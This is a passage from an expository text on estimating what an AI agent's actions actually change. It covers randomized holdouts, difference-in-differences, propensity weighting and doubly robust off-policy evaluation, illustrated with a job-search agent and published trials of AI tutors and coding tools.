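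In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that improved results on similar tasks enough to qualify but did too much harm elsewhere. These 101 failed 22.8% of the tests of their limits, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept. Without these tests, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the measured results with a model's opinion of each lesson lowered the success rate on WebArena from 39.8% to 36.7%.

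The method works because it measures what a lesson changes rather than whether the run behind it went well. But it takes 40 test tasks per lesson, and a program must be able to check the results. A billing agent could practice on test accounts, but it can't repeat a conversation with a customer who has already given up.

Giving each note an expiry date would force the agent to judge old strategies again. Xiong and colleagues tested two related rules. Deleting records that the hospital agent rarely retrieved shrank its memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its accuracy. This saves space but would keep a bad strategy that the agent uses every day. The other rule deleted records that had led to poor results when reused. On network attacks, it raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the researchers judged those results against the right answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1%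 when a model judged them. An expiry date is likely to have the same weakness, since an agent that retests a bad strategy with the same lenient judge will store it again.

Forced exploration makes the agent use an alternative in some cases, regardless of its scores. Suppose the billing agent must correct the account in a random 10% of cases. After 1,000 cases, it will have about 100 results for correcting and 900 for explaining. If the company checks whether the problems went away, it can expect to find that correcting solved 60% of them and explaining 40%, a gap nearly four times its standard error. Even if explaining had been the better method by 20 points, this much exploration would have left only two more problems unsolved per 100 customers.

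But exploration can't make up for inaccurate judgments of success. If the company counts assumed resolutions, the same 1,000 cases will give resolution rates of 59% against 68%, and the experiment will seem to confirm that the agent was right. If the company records real outcomes, it could also keep the agent out of a few low-stakes cases to learn how many billing problems go away without it.

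## Measuring the effect with a comparison group

To find out what its help changes, an agent needs to know what happens to similar people who don't get that help. The most reliable way to learn this is with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of people whom the agent would normally help but leaves alone.

### Why random assignment works

When the job-search agent chooses whom to message, it tends to choose people who are already searching hard. It could try to adjust for the differences it knows about, such as how often people log in. But its records may not include other things that affect whether someone finds work, such as their savings or a friend who is hiring, and the agent can't make up for missing information by thinking longer about its transcript.

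A coin toss is unrelated to all of these things, so if a coin decides who gets a message, both groups will contain roughly the same proportion of hard searchers, people with savings and people whose old employer is about to call. This is true even of characteristics nobody has thought of. In the notation of potential outcomes, random assignment makes the average Y(0) the same in both groups, apart from chance, and we can observe that average in the holdout. The chance differences shrink as the groups grow, unlike the differences that arise when an agent picks people itself.

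*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI math tutor that an Arizona school district made available to 6,000 middle school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. On a bell curve, that gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Barshay points out that the students who practiced more may have been more motivated. Giving access to a random half of the students and comparing everyone in the two halves would have removed that doubt.

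### A holdout for the job-search agent

Suppose the agent picks 4,800 people to write to and drafts its messages as usual. A separate program then puts a random half of them in the holdout and blocks their messages for three months. The agent shouldn't control this step, because an agent instructed to help people has good reason to make exceptions for those who seem to need help most, which would bring back the confounding. The program assigns people rather than single messages, since someone who got only some of their messages would not belong in either group.

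Before the trial starts, the operator writes down what will count as success, such as any paid job within three months of the assignment date. This prevents anyone from picking the most flattering measure afterwards. An analyst who doesn't know who got messages then looks up all 4,800 people in payroll records. If the agent did the measuring, it would have replies only from the group that got messages.

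Suppose 1,056 of the 2,400 people who got messages find work, as do 960 of the 2,400 in the holdout. The estimated effect is

1,056/2,400 − 960/2,400 = 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04

The standard error of this difference is

√(0.44 × 0.56/2,400 + 0.40 × 0.60/2,400) ≈ 0.0142

and the 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0142, or 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points. If the operator repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The best estimate is that the messages led to 96 extra jobs among the 2,400 people who got them, and the interval runs from 29 to 163.

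The calculation keeps everyone in the group the program put them in, including people who never opened their messages. Statisticians call the result an intention-to-treat effect. Dropping the people who didn't open their messages would make the comparison unfair, because the holdout would still include people who don't read their mail. If half the recipients opened a message, and unopened messages did nothing, the effect on those who opened one was 0.04/0.5, or 8 percentage points. The operator needs the 4-point effect to decide whether the service is worth running, and the 8-point effect to decide whether to try to get more people to open their messages.

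An operator may prefer a smaller holdout, but if only 10% of the 4,800 people go without messages, the interval widens to between −0.6 and 8.6 points because the holdout has only 480 people. To get the original precision with a 10% holdout, the agent would need about 13,200 people. A large service can therefore measure its effect while withholding messages from fewer people, 1,320 instead of the 2,400 in the even split.

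Trials with a comparison group predate today's language models. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested an older type of chatbot that messaged students in large university courses. The messages raised final grades and led more students to use support such as tutoring.

### People who talk, drop out or have to wait

Someone who gets a message about a vacancy may pass it on to a friend in the holdout, who may then get a job because of the agent. That would make the holdout do better than it would have without the agent, so the trial would understate the effect. The trial can also overstate the effect if people who get messages take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the holdout.

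The effect on other people can be large. In *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 81 Danish schools would get a program that tutored a few kindergartners in each school. Reading skills rose by 0.38 SD among the children it targeted, but classmates who never had a tutor also gained at least 0.19 SD. Researchers who compared tutored and untutored children within the same school would have subtracted the classmates' gain from the program's effect, and could have missed about half of it.

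The usual solution is to assign whole schools, towns or offices at random. This costs precision, because people at one employment office share a job market and their outcomes tend to move together. Compared with assigning individuals, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each office and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between offices. If the 4,800 job seekers belong to 40 offices of 120 people each and ρ is 0.02, the factor is 3.4. The trial then gives about as much information as one that assigned 1,400 people individually.

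Dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the operator relies on a survey instead of payroll records, and 5% of each group doesn't answer. Among those who answer, 44% of the recipients and 40% of the holdout have found work. If none of the missing recipients and all of the missing holdout members found work, the true difference is −1.2 points. In the opposite case, it is 8.8 points. These extremes are unlikely, but even with a 95% response rate, the operator can't rule out a harmful effect without some assumption about the missing people. Payroll records avoid most of this problem because people don't have to reply to appear in them.

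When the outcome takes months, someone has to store the list of who was in which group and return to it after the agent's run has ended. The holdout also has to stay intact until the operator measures the outcome. Measures available sooner, such as replies or applications, can be misleading. The Swedish emails, for example, got plenty of attention without helping anyone find a job.

Withholding help for the sake of a measurement is hardest to justify when there is already good evidence that the help works, but a trial is also less necessary then. When nobody knows whether the help works, the people in the holdout may be missing something useless or harmful. The University of Maryland had planned to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, Barshay reports, but its provost asked for a study first, and the study found lower grades in the classes that got the assistant. When an agent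 can't serve everyone, choosing people by lottery is also at least as fair as first come, first served.

A waiting list lets everyone get help eventually. The operator draws lots to decide who starts now and who starts in three months, and compares the two groups just before the second one starts. The trial can't measure effects after that point. People who know help is coming may also put off searching for a job themselves, which would make the agent look better than it is.

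A staggered rollout creates a comparison group from the offices that don't have the agent yet. The employment service could start the agent in ten more randomly chosen offices each quarter. In the first quarter, it can compare ten offices that have the agent with thirty that don't, then twenty with twenty, then thirty with ten. By the fourth quarter, no comparison offices remain. Because the service makes each comparison within the same quarter, it won't mistake a general rise in hiring for an effect of the agent.

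### Comparing changes

Operators often introduce an agent in one place without choosing that place at random, and later want to know whether it helped. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect by comparing how much outcomes changed there with how much they changed in a place without the agent. For example, if the agent starts work at the Riverside office but not at the Hillside office, the estimate is the change at Riverside minus the change at Hillside.

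| Share who find work within three months | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside (agent) | 38% | 45% | +7 points |
| Hillside (no agent) | 33% | 36% | +3 points |

Looking only at Riverside would suggest an effect of 7 points. Comparing the two offices afterwards would suggest 9, but Riverside was already 5 points ahead. Difference-in-differences subtracts Hillside's change from Riverside's:

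(45 − 38) − (36 − 33) = 4 points

The method assumes that Riverside would also have risen by 3 points without the agent, though the two offices don't need to be alike. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It would be false if a warehouse opened near Riverside that spring. It would also be false if the service had sent the agent there because Riverside had just had its worst quarter in years, since regression to the mean would then account for part of the 7 points. Analysts check whether the two offices moved together in earlier years, which can support the assumption but can't prove it. The estimate also depends on whether "parallel" means rising by the same number of points or by the same proportion. If Riverside would have risen by the same proportion as Hillside, the effect is about 3.5 points.

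The method can also improve a randomized trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared how much each class's scores changed from its past results, to account for some classes having always scored higher than others. Most of the tests were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI to answer them. AI tools designed by the instructors raised scores by 0.32 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Classes were assigned the tools at random, so apart from the tools' effect, trends in the two groups could differ only by chance.

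### Help that people remembered fondly

The physician Richard Cabot founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the first randomized trial of a program to keep children out of crime. Several hundred boys from industrial districts of eastern Massachusetts took part. Schools or police considered some of them "difficult" and others "average". The organizers paired boys of similar age, background and risk of delinquency, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help.

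McCord (1978) describes this help in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*. Starting in 1939, counselors visited each family about twice a month, for five years on average. Over half the boys who were helped had tutoring, over 100 got medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. The other boy in each pair only supplied information about himself.

Thirty years after the program ended, McCord compared the 253 men who had stayed in it beyond 1942 with their 253 matches. About two thirds of the treated men thought the program had helped them, according to the group NZ Skeptics. But *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, a later follow-up of the same trial, reports that McCord found they had done worse than their matches. The treated men were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental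 illness, and to have heart trouble or high blood pressure. They also had less prestigious jobs.

How much harm the program did is less clear than is usually suggested. Assessments in 1948 and 1956 had found no effect on crime, and the individual differences were very small, according to the NZ Skeptics account. But if the program had helped as much as the men believed, the treated group would probably have done better on at least one of these comparisons. The men could remember a kind counselor and a summer at camp, but they couldn't compare their lives with how they would have grown up without them. Without the untreated boys, the men's opinions would have been the best evidence available, and the program would have looked like a success.

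### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how a tool affects the time their own work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

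This result comes from tools available in early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could also have been too small to notice. Citing the 19% as the effect of AI on programmers today would be a mistake. The gap between the developers' estimate and the measured time remains more relevant, because it concerns how people judge help rather than how good the help was.

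In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR warns that both figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit.

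The random draw in the second trial worked as planned, but it covered only the people and tasks that entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason, and these were presumably the tasks where AI saved the most time. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

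An agent's operator could have the same problem. A caseworker convinced that the job-search agent works might keep the most promising people out of the trial to make sure they get a message. The comparison among the remaining people would still be fair, but it would apply only to them. The operator can avoid this by automatically drawing lots for everyone on the agent's list. METR is considering similar remedies for its own trials, such as giving every developer a fixed set of tasks.

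METR also continues to ask people for their own estimates. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times and a smaller increase in the value of people's work, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the first trial in mind.

### Asking the model what would have happened

Trials are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a model could simply estimate the counterfactual. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is the largest attempt among the studies considered here. Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude. For each one, it estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent with it. The time saved is then

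1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and its estimates implied a time saving of about 80%, which would cut a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

Anthropic checked the estimates by rewording the question, and Claude gave similar answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. It also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real programming tasks and asked how long each would take. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, since the developers knew the code. On a measure that compares the logarithms of the times, the developers did clearly better, with 0.67 to Claude's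 0.46. Showing Claude ten worked examples raised its score on that measure only to 0.48 and lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

Neither check tests the 80% figure. The programming tasks test whether Claude can tell long jobs from short ones, which is only half of the calculation. Both correlations would be the same if Claude had doubled every estimate, because they don't measure whether the times are right on average. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate, especially for short tasks, and acknowledges that it has no real-world data to check the estimates for actual conversations.

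The saving is sensitive to errors of this kind. If the 90-minute task would really have taken 60 minutes without AI, the saving falls from 80% to 70%. If the user also spends half an hour afterwards checking and correcting Claude's work, the time with AI rises from 18 minutes to 48, and the saving falls to 20%. The transcript ends when the conversation does, so Claude can't see that half hour. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss of time, though some of them tested older models.

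Claude read the transcripts as documents in a new conversation, which should have limited self-attribution bias. The larger problem is missing information about what would have happened without Claude. The question is framed as if a competent professional would otherwise have done the task, but the user might have done it more roughly or not at all. The productivity estimate also depends on how often Claude succeeded. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a later Anthropic report that accounted for this cut the company's estimate by about half.

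Researchers still use the method because it is inexpensive and can cover work that no trial could. METR (2026) applied the same two estimates to transcripts from coding agents but reported their ratio, so an 80% saving becomes a factor of five. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce changes to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, one person's daily output would have taken more than 24 hours of work on a small but growing share of days. Such estimates are better for tracking a trend than for measuring an effect, because a constant error matters less when comparing one month with the next. They still count all the work as a gain, including work that nobody would have done without AI.

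### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, and their results differ in direction as well as size.

In Sierra Leone, teachers in half of 48 classrooms used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in about half of their weekly math lessons for eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations among 1,763 students, enough to take an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The result is statistically significant, but it comes from only 48 classrooms. Some students were also missing at the end. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, lists 1,637 students in the final round of data and 1,423 with data from every round.

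*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, students who were behind in math practiced on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which sometimes included other math software. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in the chosen grades.

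It is doubtful that the tutor caused this gain. Khan Academy practice without AI has produced similar gains per hour, and students rarely asked Khanmigo for help. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial compared the whole package with the usual lessons. To isolate the tutor's effect, it would have needed a third group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

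In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organization's founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" a larger estimate from the same paper, 0.14 SD, which is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate is legitimate, like the 8 points for job seekers who opened their messages. But a school district deciding whether to buy the program should expect an effect closer to 0.08 SD, because some students will leave the remedial sessions during the year.

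At the University of Maryland, the estimated effect of an AI assistant was negative. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, randomly gave 15 of 30 instructors an AI assistant for their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Compared with sections of the same course without the assistant, sections with it had final grades 0.37 SD lower and participation in online course activities 0.90 SD lower. A later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades were 0.29 SD lower across all courses, a difference that isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

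Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant could have caused this, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If the assistant affected only those who used it, a loss of 0.29 SD across all students would mean a loss of 0.29/0.15, or 1.9 SD, among users. That would take an average student to about the 3rd percentile, which is hard to believe of a tool that many users opened only once. Either having the assistant changed the courses in some other way, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. With 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could make a noticeable difference.

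| Trial | What the researchers assigned at random | Effect on scores or grades | Use of the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 48 classrooms | +0.26 SD after eight weeks | 69% uptake |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Grades within 18 schools | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | 96% tried it, but most used it little |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 instructors | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course, −0.29 SD overall | About 15% used it at least once |

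The trials differ in too many ways for anyone to explain the pattern with confidence. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into their lessons, while students in Maryland could ignore the assistant. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default, and few instructors switched it to the setting that guided students toward an answer.

None of these tutors could have worked out its effect from its own conversations. About 74% of the requests in Maryland were for information, explanations or solutions, and the transcripts of an assistant that answered them all correctly would have looked excellent. The decline in discussion posts, assignments and quizzes was visible only in the university's course platform, and only when classes with the assistant were compared with classes without one.

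## Estimating effects from an agent's logs

Often nobody has run a trial, and the operator has only the log of an agent that chose for itself whom to help. The operator can still estimate the agent's effect if the log includes the propensity of each choice, which is the probability that the agent would choose that action in that situation. With a similar calculation, the operator can use the old version's log to estimate how a new version of the agent would have done. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any way of choosing actions.

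Suppose 3,000 job seekers fall into three equal groups. In group A, 20% find work without a message and 35% with one. In group B, 70% find work either way. In group C, 30% find work without a message and 27% with one. The averages are 40% without a message and 44% with one, so the average effect is 4 points, as in the running example. The agent messages each person in group B with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. If the results match these rates exactly, the agent's log will contain the following numbers.

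| Group | Messaged | Of these, found work | Not messaged | Of these, found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 70 | 800 | 160 |
| B | 800 | 560 | 200 | 140 |
| C | 200 | 54 | 800 | 240 |
| All | 1,200 | 684 | 1,800 | 540 |

Of the people who got a message, 57% found work, compared with 30% of the others. The apparent effect is 27 percentage points, almost seven times the real one. Group B, whose members usually find work even without a message, makes up two thirds of the people who got one but only one ninth of the others, so group membership is a confounder.

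### Weighting by propensity

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the agent's choices by dividing each outcome by the propensity of the action that preceded it. People in group A had a one in five chance of getting a message, so each one who got a message counts as five people. People in group B had a four in five chance, so each messaged person there counts as 1.25. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the general formula for estimating the value of a policy π, meaning the average outcome if the agent followed it:

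V = (1/n) Σ [ π(aₖ | xₖ) / μ(aₖ | xₖ) ] × rₖ

Here xₖ is the situation of person k, aₖ is the action the agent took, rₖ is the outcome, and μ(aₖ | xₖ) is the propensity. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would take the same action. For a policy of messaging everyone, it is 1 for people who got a message and 0 for people who didn't, so the estimate is

(70 × 5 + 560 × 1.25 + 54 × 5) / 3,000 = 1,320 / 3,000 = 44%

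and for a policy of messaging no one it is

(160 × 1.25 + 140 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) / 3,000 = 1,200 / 3,000 = 40%

With only three groups, the operator could get the same answer by comparing people within each group and averaging the effects of 15, 0 and −3 points. Weighting is more useful when the log covers too many situations to compare one at a time.

Weighted estimates can have high variance because a few people can dominate the result. The 140 people in group B who found work without a message account for 700 of the 1,200 weighted successes behind the 40% estimate. If ten more of the people in group B who got no message had found work, that estimate would have risen to 41.7% and the estimated effect would have fallen from 4 points to 2.3. The standard error of the estimated effect is 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 for a trial that randomly gave half of the same 3,000 people a message. The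 agent would need about 2.8 times as many people to match the trial's precision.

A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. The 1,200 people who got messages have an effective sample size of 800. If the agent had messaged 99% of group B, the ten people who didn't get messages would each have had a weight of 100.

Analysts often cap large weights to limit their influence, but this introduces bias. In the example, a cap of 3 would lower one estimate from 44% to about 36% and the other from 40% to about 31%.

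### Adding predictions

Another approach, the direct method, is to train a model to predict the outcome of each action in each situation, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would choose. This avoids large weights, but it fails if the predictions are wrong. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually train such a model without considering the new policy, so it may be least accurate for the actions that matter most.

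A doubly robust estimate starts with the predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

V = (1/n) Σ { r̂(xₖ, π) + [ π(aₖ | xₖ) / μ̂(aₖ | xₖ) ] × [ rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ) ] }

In this formula, r̂(xₖ, π) is the outcome the model predicts for person k under the new policy, r̂(xₖ, aₖ) is its prediction for the action the agent took, and μ̂ is the propensity the analyst believes to be correct.

Suppose the analyst uses a poor model that ignores the groups and predicts a 57% success rate for anyone who gets a message. Among the messaged people, it predicts 44 too many successes in group A, 104 too few in group B and 60 too many in group C. With the right weights, the correction is

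(−44 × 5 + 104 × 1.25 − 60 × 5) / 3,000 = −13 points

which brings 57% down to the correct 44%. The same calculation for people without a message raises a prediction of 30% to 40%.

Now suppose the predictions are right for each group, but the analyst wrongly assumes that every propensity was 0.5. The wrong weights don't bias the estimates, because they multiply prediction errors that average zero in each group. The table shows the estimates with and without a message for each combination.

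| Method | Correct propensities | Every propensity assumed to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 44% and 40% | 45.6% and 36% |
| Doubly robust, correct predictions | 44% and 40% | 44% and 40% |
| Doubly robust, predictions that ignore the groups | 44% and 40% | 57% and 30% |

The error of the doubly robust estimate within each group is

(error in the prediction) × (1 − true propensity / assumed propensity)

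and is therefore zero if either part is right. Correct predictions also reduce the variance, because the large weights then multiply only the part of each outcome that the model couldn't predict. The standard error in the example falls from 3.0 points to 2.1.

In practice, as Dudík and colleagues acknowledge, neither part is usually exact. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) warns that estimates of causal effects can be very sensitive to the analyst's assumptions, since so much of the relevant data is missing. Having two chances to be right helps little if the same missing information makes both models wrong. An analyst who doesn't know which group people belong to would get both the predictions and the propensities wrong, and would get 27 points again.

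### What the log has to contain

These methods work best when the operator records the propensity of each action at the time. Software could randomize whether each person gets the message, sending it with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and save that probability. This amounts to a randomized trial with uneven odds. The operator wouldn't need to record anyone's group for inverse propensity weighting, because the weights depend only on the saved probabilities.

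Without saved propensities, an analyst has to estimate them from what the log records about each person. This works only if the log records every confounder. Suppose a caseworker removes people from the agent's list when they mention a promising interview, and doesn't write down why. The people without messages will then include some who were about to find work. Weighting can't correct for this, because the log doesn't distinguish these people from the others.

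The agent must also have had some chance of taking each relevant action in every situation, a condition called overlap. If it had messaged everyone in group B, the log would contain no evidence about how they do without a message. Inverse propensity weighting would then count no successes from group B when estimating the success rate without messages, so it would put that rate at 17% and the effect at 27 points. A doubly robust estimate would rely on a guess for the whole group. The tutoring agent that wrote to a student after every score of 50, and never otherwise, had the same problem.

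### Free text and long conversations

Language-model agents often fail to meet these conditions. An agent may read a person's history, reason about it and send a message without anyone recording the probability that it would send nothing. If the operator has saved everything the model read and still has access to the same version, the operator can estimate that probability by rerunning the decision many times and counting the results. But if the agent sends a message in every rerun, there is no overlap.

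Large advertising systems have a similar problem. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond IPS* that at Meta, several ranking models, auctions and business rules together determine which ad a person sees, and propensities are typically "neither logged nor well-defined". They instead rely on predictions from a model trained to be most accurate about the ads that new ranking systems would choose. They also estimate what share of those choices falls where the log has little data, and recommend a live experiment when that share is large.

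Even with the right records, weighting becomes unreliable when the action is a piece of text. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short chunks of text that a model writes one at a time. If a new model is 10% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 100-token message, the message gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003.

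Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. They compared five setups that differed in model or instructions. One was a clone of the setup that had produced the log, so every response should have had a weight of 1. But their recomputed probabilities were so unreliable that the clone's effective sample size was only 26% of the full sample. For the other setups, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of what the new setup would write.

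After Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, the effective sample sizes rose above 80%, but using the estimates to pick the better of two setups worked only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Smoothing the weights can't make up for responses missing from the log. They think the method may still work for short outputs, near-identical models or choices between tools.

In one study, each setup wrote new responses, and an inexpensive judge model, calibrated on a small sample of GPT-5's grades, graded them. This method got 94% of the comparisons right, but that figure measures agreement with another model rather than with people. The method also works only when one can judge a response by reading it. An operator could have a new agent write to last year's job seekers, but nobody could find out whether those messages would have gotten them jobs.

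*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids token probabilities by comparing responses by meaning. The method gives more weight to old, human-rated responses that resemble the new model's, and uses them to correct a judge model's grades. This creates overlap between texts that share few exact words. The risk is that similar texts can have very different consequences. "You need to apply by Friday" and "You don't need to apply by Friday" differ by one word, but a job seeker would respond to them differently.

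Long conversations make the problem worse because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose an old agent chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps, and a new agent would always choose the first. Only about one in 1,024 logged runs would match the new agent's choices, and each of those would have a weight of 1,024.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this in agents that shopped online, answered questions and did simulated household and science tasks. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers gave the standard methods the old models' token probabilities, which an operator would often lack because a company doesn't release them or has deleted the model. Even with those probabilities, simple weighting produced a ranking that had an average correlation of −0.61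 with the true ranking, so it tended to rank worse agents higher. The average correlation for doubly robust estimates was −0.15.

They had more success with a world model, a simulator trained on the logs to predict what an agent will see after each action. The new agent acts in the simulator one step at a time, and the resulting rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings. But five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. Such versions are easier to tell apart than two competent agents. The test also covered only rankings, so an operator couldn't use the results to say how many people an agent had helped. For a job-search agent, the simulator would still have to predict how a person's life would go after a message that was never sent.

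### Smaller decisions and small experiments

An operator can make the problem manageable by evaluating a simple decision, such as whether to send a message, instead of the message's exact wording. The estimate then applies to the kind of messages the agent writes.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with a health coach that seven students used. They reduced each response to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. The coach hadn't recorded its propensities, so they estimated them from the log. Their estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

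Always using a tool got 0.30 on Ozolcer and Bae's main score, which combined user ratings, tool results and engagement, compared with 0.04 for never using one. This result depended on how they weighted the parts of the score, because never using a tool came out slightly ahead on the unweighted objective measure and on estimated satisfaction. They also found that constant tool use harmed people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but they had only seven students across four such categories, an average of fewer than two per category. They call these findings early and don't claim to have measured the coach's long-run value. They had no randomized trial to check the estimates against.

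Combining a small experiment with the log is more reliable. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider people who choose between language models and rate the results. Someone who likes short answers may choose a concise model and also rate it highly, so ratings in the log partly reflect who chose each model. Their solution requires a small experiment that assigns models at random, which shows how people rate different outputs when they haven't chosen the model. It also requires running each model on saved requests, so that the analyst can use the experiment to predict how people would rate its outputs. The large log serves only to make these predictions more precise.

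This assumes that each model responds to a single saved request. The assumption fails in a longer conversation, because people's unrecorded traits affect what they write next and therefore what the model replies. The experiment must also include outputs similar to those the analyst wants to evaluate. For the job-search agent, a small trial of randomly assigned messages could help predict the results of similar messages, but not those of a completely new approach.

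### Checking the adjustments at Facebook

Researchers can test these adjustments by applying them where a randomized experiment has already measured the effect. The largest tests of this kind used advertising on Facebook, where software chooses which ads each person sees. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) point out that this software looks for the people most likely to respond, much as the job-search agent favored group B.

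A 2019 article from the same project compared estimates from common adjustment methods with the results of 15 experiments. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019), reports that the methods generally overestimated the effect of the ads but sometimes significantly underestimated it. An advertiser therefore can't correct the estimates with a standard discount.

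Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They set aside the randomly chosen control groups and compared people who had seen an ad with eligible people who hadn't. One method, propensity score matching, sorted people into 100 bands by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compared the two groups within each band. The other, double machine learning, combined a propensity model with a model of outcomes, as doubly robust estimation does.

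The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which an ad increased the share of its viewers who took a given step.

| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

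Both methods came closer to the experiment's result than an unadjusted comparison did in roughly four fifths of cases. But in three quarters of cases, the double machine learning result still differed from the experiment's by more than chance would explain.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing data rather than poor models. Facebook ran an auction each time it could show someone an ad, using constantly changing details that it didn't save. The researchers therefore knew a great deal about each person but not the propensity at the time of each auction. The operator of a language-model agent could have more complete data, because it can save everything the model read before acting. It would still lack information about other people's decisions, such as a caseworker's edits to the list.

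Advertising is also an unusually hard test. The median ad increased the share of viewers who completed a final step by only 0.02 percentage points, so even a small remaining difference between the groups could be larger than the effect. An agent with a larger effect might be easier to evaluate. But the adjustments did worse when ads were aimed at people who had already shown an interest in the advertiser, and when many people would have acted without the ad. Similar conditions are common for agents that help people, because those people have often asked for help and often improve without it.

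## Uplift modeling: finding whom an action helps

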